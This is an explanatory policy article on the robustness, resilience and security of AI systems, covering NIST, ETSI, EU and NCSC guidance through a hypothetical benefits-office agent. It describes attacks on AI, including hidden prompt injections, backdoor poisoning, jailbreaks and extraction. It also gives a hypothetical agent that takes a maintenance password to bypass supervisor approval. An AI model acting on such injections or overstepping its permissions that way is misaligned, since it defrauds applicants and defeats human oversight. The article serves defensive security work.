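# Robustness, resilience and security of AI systems as a policy concern

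## What robustness, resilience and security mean for an AI system

Robustness, resilience and security are three properties that governments, standards bodies and sector supervisors want from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Robustness is a system's ability to keep performing as intended when inputs or conditions, including hostile ones, differ from those its developers built it for. Resilience is its ability to withstand an attack or failure and return quickly to acceptable operation. Security means protecting the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability against people who try to read what they should not, tamper with its data or behaviour, or knock it out of service.

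Much of the security risk to AI systems is old, because they run on servers, networks and software libraries, and attackers have been breaking into those for decades. The newer risks come from the way a model learns. Training fits the model's rules to examples, and nobody ends up with a complete list of the inputs on which it will go wrong. An AI-specific vulnerability is a weakness that comes from how a model learns or processes input, rather than from a flaw in the ordinary software around it.

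Policymakers disagree about what robustness, resilience and security require in practice and who must prove that a system has them, though few would argue against any of the three. Some treat achieving them as an extension of ordinary cybersecurity. Others would limit what AI may do, write robustness into product law, plan for AI failures, or rely mainly on voluntary standards.

### Where the properties come apart

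An imaginary benefits office uses an AI agent, meaning an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal. The agent reads applicants' letters, works out what has changed (a new address, a lost job, a doctor's certificate) and updates the case files the office uses to calculate payments.

Suppose the health ministry redesigns its medical certificate and puts the expiry date where the issue date used to be. The agent then enters the wrong date in thousands of files before a clerk notices. The system is not robust, because a change in the certificate's layout was enough to cause these errors. It still appears secure, since nobody has broken in, no secret has leaked and the servers are running normally.

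Security can also fail while robustness stays the same. If an intruder uses a clerk's stolen password to copy every case file in the office, the office has had a serious security failure, but the agent still reads letters as accurately as it did the day before.

Of the three properties, resilience depends least on the model. If an office logs every change, can restore yesterday's files and still employs people who know how to read a medical certificate, an agent that fails twice a year does limited damage. An office with a much better agent but without these arrangements might stop paying people for a week the first time something breaks.

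### The same words in four official texts

The closest thing to a common vocabulary is the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), which European standards bodies adopted without modification. It defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances", and resilience as its ability to recover operational condition quickly after an incident.

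"Any circumstances" is a demanding standard, since no camera-based system performs as well in total darkness as in light. ISO/IEC's separate quality model for AI uses the same phrase but makes robustness a matter of degree. arc42, a reference site for software architects, quotes it as the "degree to which" a system stays functionally correct. This definition is more practical because a buyer can ask how robust a product is and over what range of conditions. ISO/IEC (2023), in a standard on the robustness of neural networks, note that this quality model classifies robustness as part of reliability. An older engineering definition, which SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)* dates to 2010, concerns correct functioning despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions. That wording doesn't fit attacks on AI well, because the input that fools a model is often valid, such as a normal image file or a letter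 in good English.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes much of the US government's technical guidance on security. Its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 describes a robust system in milder terms, as one that maintains its performance under "a variety of circumstances". The framework groups robustness with validity and reliability, and resilience with security. It describes a resilient system as one that withstands unexpected adverse events or changes and degrades safely and gracefully when necessary. Security includes resilience, along with the means to avoid, protect against and respond to attacks.

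NIST's definition of resilience covers some of what ISO/IEC 22989 calls robustness, and other texts define resilience more broadly still. ISO/IEC (2024), a draft of a systems-engineering standard whose final version appeared in June 2026, describes resilience as the capability to avoid, withstand and recover from adversity, including both security threats and internal faults. NIST's computer security glossary lists several definitions. The most useful for a supervisor is probably the one that requires recovery "in a time frame consistent with mission needs", because somebody then has to name the time frame. A benefits office that took a month to recover would still satisfy a definition that required only recovery.

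The 2019 AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) cover robustness, security and safety in a single principle, without separating the terms. Under this principle, AI systems should function appropriately in normal use, in foreseeable use or misuse and in other adverse conditions, without posing unreasonable safety or security risks. This works as a statement of intent that governments could all sign, but it gives little help to anyone who has to write a test.

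The EU's AI Act distinguishes technical robustness from cybersecurity by the cause of the problem. Recital 75 ties robustness to errors, faults, inconsistencies and unexpected situations in the system or its surroundings. Recital 76 ties cybersecurity to malicious third parties who exploit the system's vulnerabilities to change its use, behaviour or performance. The recitals are explanatory, and the binding duties are in Article 15. Both recitals use the word "resilient", so the EU seems to treat resilience as success at either robustness or cybersecurity rather than as a third property.

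An attack that breaks into nothing and only feeds the model an input that makes it fail is hard to classify. Recital 76 puts it under cybersecurity. Researchers who study such attacks usually call the ability to withstand them robustness, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, follows that usage. An engineer who reports that a system "is robust" may mean that it survived a hostile test, while a lawyer working from recital 75 takes this to mean that it copes with bad scans and new forms. The broad definition of robustness, which covers both hostile and accidental inputs, avoids this misunderstanding but overlaps somewhat with security.

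### Faults, attacks and actions nobody instructed

US federal agencies have called AI "super intelligence", or SI, since an executive order of 29 September 2026 told them to. The order did not change the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in "What's In A Name?" (November 2026). In these agencies' documents, the term means AI in general and does not imply that a system is smarter than people, so "SI agent" means "AI agent". NIST's topic page *Super intelligence*, first published in 2017, had its new title by 30 September 2026.

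Three quite different kinds of problem can each leave the benefits office with a case file containing an entry that should not be there.

The redesigned medical certificate is a change in conditions that exposes a fault. Nobody intended the resulting errors. The office can estimate how often they occur by checking a random sample of files, and once someone fixes the fault, it stays fixed until conditions change again.

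Attackers choose their inputs deliberately, so a system's average accuracy does not show how often an attack will succeed. Suppose an applicant adds a line to the foot of a letter, in white text on white paper, telling the agent to mark the applicant's income as verified. The clerk can't see the line, but the agent reads it. The office may have found that its agent handles 99.9% of letters correctly, but it measured this on letters from people who were not trying to fool the agent. An attacker looks for something that works among the remaining 0.1% and, after finding it, can use it every time. If the office starts filtering out white text, the attacker may switch to tiny text.

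In an example of the last kind, the office tells its agent to clear the backlog by Friday, but some files are locked until a supervisor approves them. The agent finds a maintenance password in a shared folder, uses it to unlock the files and closes them. No letter contained a hidden command, and no member of staff asked the agent to bypass the approval.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, calls such an event a "control incident". The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but it may also apply to those that deploy them. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security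 measures its operator uses to set the scope of the task or maintain human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the action. If an alert had stopped the benefits agent after it found the password but before it used it, that would have been a near-miss.

The three agencies distinguish control incidents from attacks in a footnote. They count actions that result from an adversary's injected prompt or a deliberately sabotaged model as instructed, because an adversary gave the instruction. The white-text letter is therefore an attack, even though the agent carried it out. The agencies also distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers on its own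 initiative. A control incident may also not involve computer security at all, as when an agent makes unauthorised payments.

The agent that misread the certificate did its job badly but stayed within its permissions, so by these definitions the error is not a control incident.

These categories are harder to tell apart in practice. A supervisor who finds a wrongly closed file cannot tell from the file alone which of the three things happened. The supervisor also needs the original letter, the agent's log of its actions and the record of who gave it which permissions. For this reason, NIST, NSA and CISA include collecting and retaining evidence among their ten practices. It can also be unclear how far an instruction extends. "Clear the backlog by Friday" did not mention passwords, but it did put pressure on the agent. The agencies' definition covers implicit as well as explicit policies,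 which suggests that an operator's vague or hurried wording would not make the result an instructed action, but that reading will have to be tested in an actual case.

### AI as the target and AI as the tool

The robustness, resilience and security of AI systems concern attacks on the AI itself, such as a command that a criminal hides in a letter because an office's AI will process it. Discussions of "AI and cybersecurity" often don't separate these from attacks that use AI, such as when a criminal has a chatbot write two hundred convincing forged letters to send to the office.

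Malicious use of AI can also affect the security of AI systems by speeding up the search for weaknesses. Vassilev and colleagues expect malicious users to use generative models to find software vulnerabilities, and suggest that defenders use similar tools to find them first. NIST, NSA and CISA advise anyone working with capable agents to build security controls on the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. A weakness that once went unnoticed for a year is riskier to leave unfixed when searching for it takes so little effort.

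The subjects overlap in one case, the "jailbreak". Developers train many models to refuse dangerous requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets round the refusal. It is an attack on an AI system, but its eventual victim may be someone else. Vassilev and colleagues give it a separate category, "misuse enablement".

### How the attacks work, from training to use

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of AI models. The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy classifies these attacks by the type of system, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, control and knowledge. The taxonomy does not cover ordinary break-ins to the underlying computers or errors that occur without an adversary.

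| Attack | What the attacker needs | What it could do at the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain compromise | Control of a model, dataset or component that others will use | The agent arrives with a secret phrase that makes it approve any claim |
| Data poisoning | Control of some data the model learns from or looks up | Doctored sample letters teach the model to trust one landlord's rent statements |
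| Adversarial example | Control of the input | Faint marks on a scanned payslip turn 900 into 300 |
| Prompt injection | Control of some text the model reads | A hidden line tells the agent to mark income as verified |
| Extraction | The ability to send queries, in most cases | Patient questioning brings out another applicant's details |
| Denial of service | The ability to send queries, or control of data or text that reaches the model | One letter sets off an endless task and the post piles up |

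**Data poisoning** happens during training, when an attacker adds or alters some of the examples the model learns from. Crude poisoning makes the model worse at everything, while targeted poisoning changes its output for a few chosen cases. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker plants examples that tie a trigger, such as an odd word or a small pattern, to an output the attacker has chosen. The model then behaves normally until somebody presents the trigger, which ordinary tests are unlikely to contain.

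Attackers can tamper with training data fairly easily because developers of large models collect text and images from all over the web. Some dataset publishers distribute only a list of web addresses and leave the downloading to others, so an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and change their content. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that publishers post a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of each file, for downloaders to check. The hash reveals later tampering but not poisoned data that was already in the file when the publisher collected it. Systems that keep learning from users after release are exposed for as long as they run, as Microsoft found in 2016 when it withdrew its chatbot Tay less than a day after release.

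Data poisoning can also affect a model after training. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers. Researchers have shown that a single crafted document in the collection can be enough to steer the answers.

**Supply-chain compromise** exploits the fact that most organisations do not train their own models, but take a general-purpose model from a developer, adapt it and connect it to their software. Some of the risk is the same as with a bad software library, but a backdoor in a model is harder to inspect because it is spread through millions of numbers and contains no suspicious line of code. Backdoors can survive both a customer's further training and later safety training, and Vassilev and colleagues conclude that scanning for known software vulnerabilities will not find them.

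**Adversarial examples** are inputs altered, often slightly, so that a model in use gives a wrong output. Such changes have made image classifiers mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. For a model *f* and an input *x* with correct label *y*, the attacker looks for a change δ such that *f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *y*, while keeping the size of δ below a limit ε small enough that a person would not notice the change. A "white-box" attacker, who has the model's internals, can calculate how the model's error responds to each pixel of an image and adjust every pixel in the direction that increases the error. A "black-box" attacker, who can only send inputs and see outputs, finds the change by trial and error or develops it on a similar model, because an attack that works on one model often works on another. A "gray-box" attacker has partial knowledge, and may know a model's architecture but not its parameters.

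**Prompt injection** is an attack on language models that requires no mathematics. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one run of text. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the vulnerabilities in language-model applications to this lack of separation. They compare prompt injection to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database executes it.

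In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. Some jailbreaks of this sort tell the model to begin its reply with "Sure"; others phrase the request in a form that the model can understand but that its safety training did not cover. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a web page, email or letter that the model later reads for a user, who is often the one harmed. The attacker can put the instructions in an invisible part of the document, encode them and ask the model to decode them, or plant a short line that sends the model to another page for the rest. Researchers have also described injections that spread, such as a malicious email that makes an email assistant send copies to everyone in its owner's address book.

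**Extraction** attacks obtain information about a model or its training data. Models memorise parts of their training data, and some will repeat it in response to suitable questions. Vassilev and colleagues report that certain models reveal details such as email addresses at rates above 8%, though they sometimes attach them to the wrong person. A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular person's record was in the training data. One common method checks the model's error on the record and guesses "yes" if the error is unusually low. If the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, knowing that someone's record was included is enough to reveal their diagnosis. Other attacks use large numbers of queries to work out the model's structure or build an imitation of it, often in preparation for white-box attacks, which rely on knowledge of the model's internals.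 Computer security specialists would call all of these breaches of confidentiality, while the machine-learning literature mostly uses the term "privacy", even when the only secret at stake is the company's.

**Denial of service** makes the system slow or useless. An attacker with ordinary access can send inputs that increase the energy and time a model needs for each answer. With an indirect injection, the attacker can make the model perform a long, pointless task before each reply, tell it not to use its search tool, or make it replace letters with lookalikes that the next program in the chain fails to recognise. An attacker with access to the training data can also poison it for the same purpose.

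The European draft standard *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), written to support the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, has a similar list. Its headings cover data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, and a further clause covers generative models. Under each of the five headings, it sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the problem. Because these measures go beyond prevention, the standard covers some aspects of resilience as well as security.

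### What changes when the system is an agent

An agent runs in a loop in which software prompts the model, carries out the action the model's output selects, and puts the result into the next prompt. An injected instruction can therefore make an agent run code or send data outside the organisation, whereas in a chatbot it produces a bad answer, which a person may or may not believe. The instruction can also affect the agent's later work. At the benefits office, if the hidden line in the letter makes the agent write a note into the case file, the agent will read that note again when the applicant next writes, by which time the letter may be in an archive.

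The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy covered agents in less than a page and described security research on them as being in its early stages. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, Special Publication 2400-102, which focuses on attacks on agents and defences against them. It keeps the general index of attacks and adds a separate one for agents. The public can comment until 18 December.

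The index in the 2025 edition gives each entry its own code, such as NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection. When Vassilev presented that edition, the reasons given for having an index included making references precise and helping people build products that check compliance. With an index for agents, a benefits office could name in a contract the attacks a supplier must test against, where today it might write "appropriate security". The contract would still need a separate clause for the agent that takes a maintenance password without permission, because that case involves no attacker.

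## The view that securing AI extends ordinary cybersecurity

Long before the benefits office bought its agent, it had a security officer, a yearly audit, rules about who may open which case file and a plan for restoring the files after a break-in. The agencies that write cybersecurity guidance in the US, the UK and Europe think these people and procedures should handle most of the agent's security. A model needs some extra measures, but the office can add them to its existing security programme.

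Victoria Pillitteri, who leads NIST's work on risk management guidance for federal information security, wrote in NIST's *Cybersecurity and AI* that the controls AI systems need are in many respects "no different than those required for any type of software". A control is a specific safeguard, such as a quarterly review of every account. She concluded that NIST's new guidance should cover only the controls that AI changes, since repeating the others would help nobody.

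Much of the case for this view is that AI runs on ordinary servers and networks. An intruder who controls a model's server can copy the model, replace it or switch it off, even if the model has been trained to resist trick inputs. NIST describes the security of AI systems as "closely intertwined" with that of the infrastructure they run on. In its *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, the agency has drafted separate guidance for the computers on which developers train large models, on the grounds that protecting the models depends on protecting those computers.

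Another practical argument is that an organisation's trained security staff can cover a new kind of system within months, while a separate discipline of AI security would need its own auditors and budget. The organisation would also have to decide which team was responsible for an AI agent's password. "It's not a rip and replace," Pillitteri said of the coming guidance, in Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). NIST is treating incident response similarly. It held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists an update to its existing incident response guidelines among the next steps, alongside possible new resources for model developers.

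### From joint guidelines to a European standard

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and CISA in the US released their *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* on 26 November 2023. According to CISA (2023), 23 cybersecurity organisations endorsed the document, which follows the "Secure by Design" principle that whoever builds a product should make it secure before selling it. The guidelines give developers this responsibility because users typically lack the "visibility and/or expertise" to assess the risks of the systems they use (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines*, 2023).

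The British government then turned this advice into something closer to a list of requirements. It consulted between May and August 2024 and reported 123 responses, mostly from organisations, with 80% supporting its plan to publish a voluntary code and use it to help create a global standard. It published the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025. Consistent with the view that securing AI extends ordinary cybersecurity, the government told readers to treat the code as an addendum to its code of practice for software in general. But it also gave reasons why AI needed an addendum, including data poisoning and indirect prompt injection.

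In April 2025 ETSI, one of Europe's three official standards bodies, published TS 104 223, a technical specification with 13 principles in five phases. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* (2025) said the specification appeared indistinguishable from the British code, whose role ETSI had not mentioned. An ETSI spokesperson then credited the UK's science and technology department and the NCSC, "who wrote the precursor guidance".

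The specification became a full European standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025, after a three-month approval procedure. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. The standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), keeps most of the British wording. Its definition of end-users refers to expectations that "the voluntary Code" has placed on developers, although the standard contains no such code. The standard is separate from the CEN-CENELEC draft that supports the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement.

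### Phases, roles and two small words

EN 304 223 groups its principles by stage of a system's life cycle. Each example in the table applies one of the standard's requirements to the benefits office.

| Phase | Principles | At the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security as well as function; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility | Clerks' security training covers AI threats relevant to their own jobs |
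| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate | The office keeps an inventory of its AI assets and what connects to what |
| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities | Clerks receive guidance on the agent's limits and likely failures |
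| Secure maintenance | 11. Maintain updates and patches; 12. Monitor behaviour | The office logs what the agent and the clerks do |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | On retiring the agent, the office securely deletes its data and settings |

Each principle has numbered provisions, most of which name who has to act. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System Operators embed it in their own infrastructure and run it. Data Custodians keep the data intact and control who may use it. One organisation can hold several roles. The benefits office is a System Operator, and a Data Custodian for its case files, while the company that sold it the agent is a Developer. If the office's own technicians retrained the model on old letters, the office would also become a Developer, with all of a Developer's duties.

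The clerks are End-users, who mostly receive information and have few duties beyond protecting sensitive data. It is less clear where the applicants belong. ETSI defines its fifth group, Affected Entities, as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on their output. Read literally, that excludes an applicant whose rent money depends on the agent. The phrase is probably a drafting error, and it also appears in the British code.

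In the British code, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, as in ETSI's drafting rules. The code is voluntary, so even its requirements bind only organisations that say they follow it or whose customers require them to by contract.

The choice between *shall* and *should* matters a good deal in some provisions. System Operators *shall* log system and user actions, but they *should* analyse the logs for signs of attack, so an office could conform without anyone reading its logs. They *shall* adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI, but they *should* ensure that they can restore a known good state. Developers *should* keep a log of changes to system prompts, the standing instructions that govern how a model behaves. Testing before deployment is required, while hiring independent testers is only recommended. An office writing a contract for an agent would do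 well to make several of these recommendations obligations.

### How NIST builds a control overlay

ETSI wrote a new, fairly short list and expects organisations to fit it to their existing security work. NIST instead starts with a very long list that federal agencies already use, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually known as SP 800-53. It is a catalogue of safeguards against risks ranging from hostile attacks to human error and natural disasters. A control overlay is a selection from such a catalogue, adapted to one kind of system or use.

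In January 2026, NIST issued an annotated outline of an overlay for predictive AI, meaning models that forecast or classify (NIST, 2026). The outline shows how this will work for AI in two cases, a model that reads sensor data to predict when machinery will fail and one that screens job applicants' CVs.

NIST assumes that the organisation already has a working security programme and has put in place the catalogue's "moderate" baseline, a standard set of controls for systems whose failure would do serious, though not catastrophic, harm. It then takes the attacks in the 2025 edition of its taxonomy and finds the controls in the catalogue that address each one. Some will already be in the baseline, and others will be new to the organisation. Finally, NIST tailors the controls. It may change a control's wording, suggest values for blanks in the catalogue, or add guidance on what the control means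 for AI.

Vulnerability scanning (RA-05) is an example of tailoring. The catalogue lets each organisation set how often it scans. The outline suggests scanning when the system goes into service, after any significant change to the model or its data pipeline, and at further intervals that depend on the risk. The guidance adds that scans should cover machine-learning libraries and model files, which an existing scanning routine may well miss. The entry ends with the codes of the attacks it addresses, so a reader can trace the control back to the threat.

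The eleven controls that the outline works through this way are decent evidence for the view. Five are already in the moderate baseline. NIST proposed no change to the wording of any control; it added guidance to all eleven and suggested a value for a blank in one. But these are only examples. Nearly fifty more controls are listed for possible inclusion, from voltage regulators to differential privacy, a mathematical technique that limits what a model can reveal about any one person, and the hardest cases may be among them. Predictive models are also a weaker test than agents, because a model that scores CVs doesn't normally take further action.

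NIST plans overlays for five uses:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single AI agent
- using several agents together
- developing AI systems

The overlays will be optional to use and will come out in four volumes, with both agent uses in the last, plus an introductory report on method. Progress has been slower than NIST hoped. NIST (2025) released a concept paper in August 2025, and the outline followed in January 2026. Full drafts of the introduction and the predictive volume were due by the end of June 2026. Washington Technology reported that by May, Pillitteri expected the predictive draft in the summer and the agent draft in late summer or early autumn, with final versions by 2027. On 20 October 2026 the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*,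 still listed only the concept paper and the outline. That day's update recorded the project's change of name from COSAiS to COSIS, after the executive order on "super intelligence".

NIST's companion project, the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Cyber AI Profile, is more general. It takes the outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used guide for managers, and notes what AI changes about each. NIST collected known threats and countermeasures, checked how far the framework already covered them, and recorded what was specific to AI. Only one of the profile's three subjects is the security of AI systems; the other two are attacks and defences that use AI. NIST released a preliminary draft in December 2025 and held three working sessions in April and May 2026. The project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the status as "Reviewing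 Comments".

### Two controls at the benefits office

The overlay for agents has not been published, so an auditor at the benefits office would have to use the European standard and the predictive outline. Together they give enough guidance to check access and data integrity.

Least privilege, AC-06 in NIST's catalogue, means giving each person or program only the access its job requires. The outline applies this to "non-human identities", including AI agents, and suggests giving each service its own account so that services don't share a login. ETSI similarly requires that an AI system's permissions on other systems are "only provided as required for functionality", after a risk assessment.

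The auditor would begin with the agent's job, which requires it to read the post and write to a few fields, such as addresses and employment status. An account that can also approve claims has too much access. If the agent logs in under a clerk's name, nobody can tell from the logs which of them changed a file. The auditor would ask who approved each permission and when anyone last reviewed it. The auditor would then use the agent's account to try to open the shared folder that holds the maintenance password and to unlock a file that is waiting for a supervisor. Both attempts should fail and appear in the log.

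This control is very useful because it works without anyone understanding the model. An agent that cannot open the folder cannot take the password, whether it is following a hidden instruction or trying to clear the backlog. An agent with no write access to the income field cannot mark an income as verified, even if the white text at the foot of the letter contains an instruction to do so. But the agent needs permission to change addresses, and a hidden line with a false address would make it misuse that permission.

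The relevant control for data integrity is SI-07, which covers unauthorised changes to software and information. NIST has listed it for the overlay but has not yet written the guidance. ETSI is more specific. It requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes for the model components they pass on and, when they train on public data, to document where the data came from and how they obtained it. The auditor can then check that the office is running the model the developer released by computing the hash of the model file on the office's server and comparing it with the developer's.

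The sample letters that the office used to adapt the model are harder to check. Suppose someone slipped 20 doctored letters in favour of one landlord into a set of 10,000. An auditor who picks 30 letters at random and compares them with the original scans has about a 6% chance of drawing any of the 20. The change history is more useful because it shows who could edit the set and whether anyone did so after its approval. If the office also records each letter's source and date, it can find every letter from that landlord once the fraud is discovered. ETSI gives a similar reason for recording the sources of training data, and warns that developers are likely to discover poisoning only after training, if at all.

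ETSI has since published 18 metrics for data quality. *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026) reports that tests of the metrics on real datasets found privacy risks and gender bias. The metrics give auditors figures to use alongside the paperwork, though 20 letters in 10,000 would probably not change those figures much.

### Passing the audit with a gullible model

Neither control makes the model harder to fool, and critics of the checklist approach can cite the texts in support. ETSI requires developers and operators to design systems that "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure", but does not specify which attacks, how many attempts, or how many successful attacks count as failure. It also requires developers to test everything they release as part of a security assessment, but sets no pass mark. Under NIST's outline, an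 organisation should not deploy a model that misses its quality metrics, but the organisation chooses the metrics. An office could therefore test its agent with five well-known injection phrases, record that the agent resisted four, and report that it had done the required testing.

Some of the borrowed controls may also fit language models badly. The outline recommends checking inputs for system commands, as existing tools do for SQL injection. This is sensible for a model that scores CVs, because a CV should not contain database commands and a filter can recognise them by their fixed grammar. But a prompt injection can be written in ordinary English, such as "Please treat my income as verified", which an honest applicant might also write. If prompt injection has no complete fix, as many researchers believe, a control that relies on detecting it will always miss some attacks.

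Holders of the view can accept nearly all of this. ETSI's text warns that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" after an organisation has applied its controls. The chair of its AI security committee was less careful when the standard came out, saying that organisations could now have "full confidence" in AI systems, as quoted in Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*. The standard also has a procedure for weaknesses that nobody can remove. A developer who cannot resolve a threat must tell the operator, who must take it into account and warn the people using the system. The operator can then cut the agent's access, add human oversight or decide not to use an agent for that job.

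Security staff have long worked this way with people. Training never stops every clerk from falling for forged emails, so offices require a second signature before money moves. By this reasoning, an office should assume that any message could fool its AI agent, and arrange the agent's work accordingly. A fixed pass mark would also go out of date quickly. Pillitteri concedes that NIST's standards cannot keep pace with AI, and a system's score against the attacks of December 2025 would give a buyer little idea of how it would handle attacks a year later.

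The reply is convincing where the harm lies outside the agent's job, as with the maintenance password, but weaker where the attacker wants to misuse the job itself. Even then, the office can use an ordinary control, such as writing to the old address and waiting a week before it sends money to the new one. That takes staff time and delays payments to people who really have moved. ETSI lets operators weigh the cost of a control "in line with their corporate risk tolerance", so the office decides how much fraud to accept, although the applicant goes without the rent money.

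## The view that AI has weaknesses no patch removes

A hidden line with a false address can get past a well-run benefits office because changing addresses is part of its AI agent's job. Many government security specialists, machine-learning researchers and AI companies doubt that any current kind of model will ever reliably ignore such lines. They think policy should assume that someone will fool the model, and should limit what the model can reach and do when that happens.

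Some of them also think that securing AI extends ordinary cybersecurity. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) and five other cyber agencies, from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, released joint guidance on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It tells organisations to manage AI security within their existing frameworks, never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The last instruction rules out some uses entirely, whatever controls an organisation has in place. The Frontier Model Forum, a joint body of AI companies, is more doubtful about the existing frameworks. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) describes a new class of security challenges that those frameworks were "not designed to address".

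### Commands and data in one run of text

NIST's taxonomy compares prompt injection to SQL injection. In December 2025, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, called this comparison dangerous because SQL injection has a proper fix, and security staff who take the comparison literally will expect one for prompt injection too.

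The fix is the parameterised query. A programmer writes the command in advance with a blank in it, such as "find the file whose surname is ___", and the database interprets the command before anyone fills in the blank. It then treats whatever a visitor types as a surname. If the visitor types a command to delete every file, the database searches for a person with that surname and finds nobody.

A language model has no equivalent of the blank. The software around it joins the office's standing instructions, the clerk's request and the applicant's letter into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses that sequence, *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, to compute a probability for each possible next token, *p*(*t*ₙ₊₁ | *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ). The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Nothing in the calculation guarantees that the office's instructions take priority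 over the applicant's letter.

Developers can put tags around the letter and train the model to give less weight to orders that appear between them. This often works, but the tags are also tokens in the sequence, and the training only makes the model less likely to obey the letter. David C advises being wary of filters that block known phrases and of any product whose seller claims that it "stops" prompt injection.

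David C prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that has more authority than the person making a request and can be tricked into using it for that person. Programmers can normally fix such a program by making it check who is asking. A language model can't make that check reliably, because the request and the material it is processing arrive together. David C therefore treats prompt injection as a risk to reduce and contain. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs" (large language models).

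### How far the claim goes

Nobody quoted here has proved that a fix is impossible. David C's view that prompt injection may well never be fully mitigated is a forecast. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), from ETH Zurich, Google, IBM and elsewhere, limit their claim to the current class of language models. They think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer "meaningful and reliable safety guarantees" as long as agents and their defences both rely on such models. They point to image classifiers, where adversarial examples remain an open problem after more than a decade of research.

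Companies that build agents have conceded much the same. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) calls prompt injection "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs". OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about an agent that works inside a web browser, compares the problem to scams aimed at people and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". These statements deserve some weight because they don't help the companies sell agents, although OpenAI's appears in a post about how well its defences are improving.

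### Designing for a model that will be fooled

Least privilege takes a stricter form under this view. In ordinary security, an account keeps its permissions all day. David C passes on a rule from an online exchange between the software developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. For example, an applicant may report a new address or ask a question but can't declare their own income verified, so an agent reading that applicant's letter can't mark that income as verified either.

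**No single agent should combine three powers.** Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against giving one system access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world, since an attacker can use the combination to steal the data. Meta turned the warning into a design rule. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of the following:

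- input from people the organisation has no reason to trust
- access to sensitive systems or private data
- the ability to change something or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three must work under supervision, usually with a person approving its actions. Adding "change something" matters for the benefits office because an agent that can edit case files but cannot send anything outside the office avoids Willison's trifecta, yet a fraudster could still use it to get paid.

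**A person should approve actions that are hard to reverse.** The six agencies recommend that several agents approve an action when the stakes are moderate, and that a human also approve it when they are high. Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it looks. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that users approve roughly 93% of the permission requests from its coding agent, Claude Code. Many of those requests may be harmless, but Anthropic also found that users pay less attention as the requests pile up.

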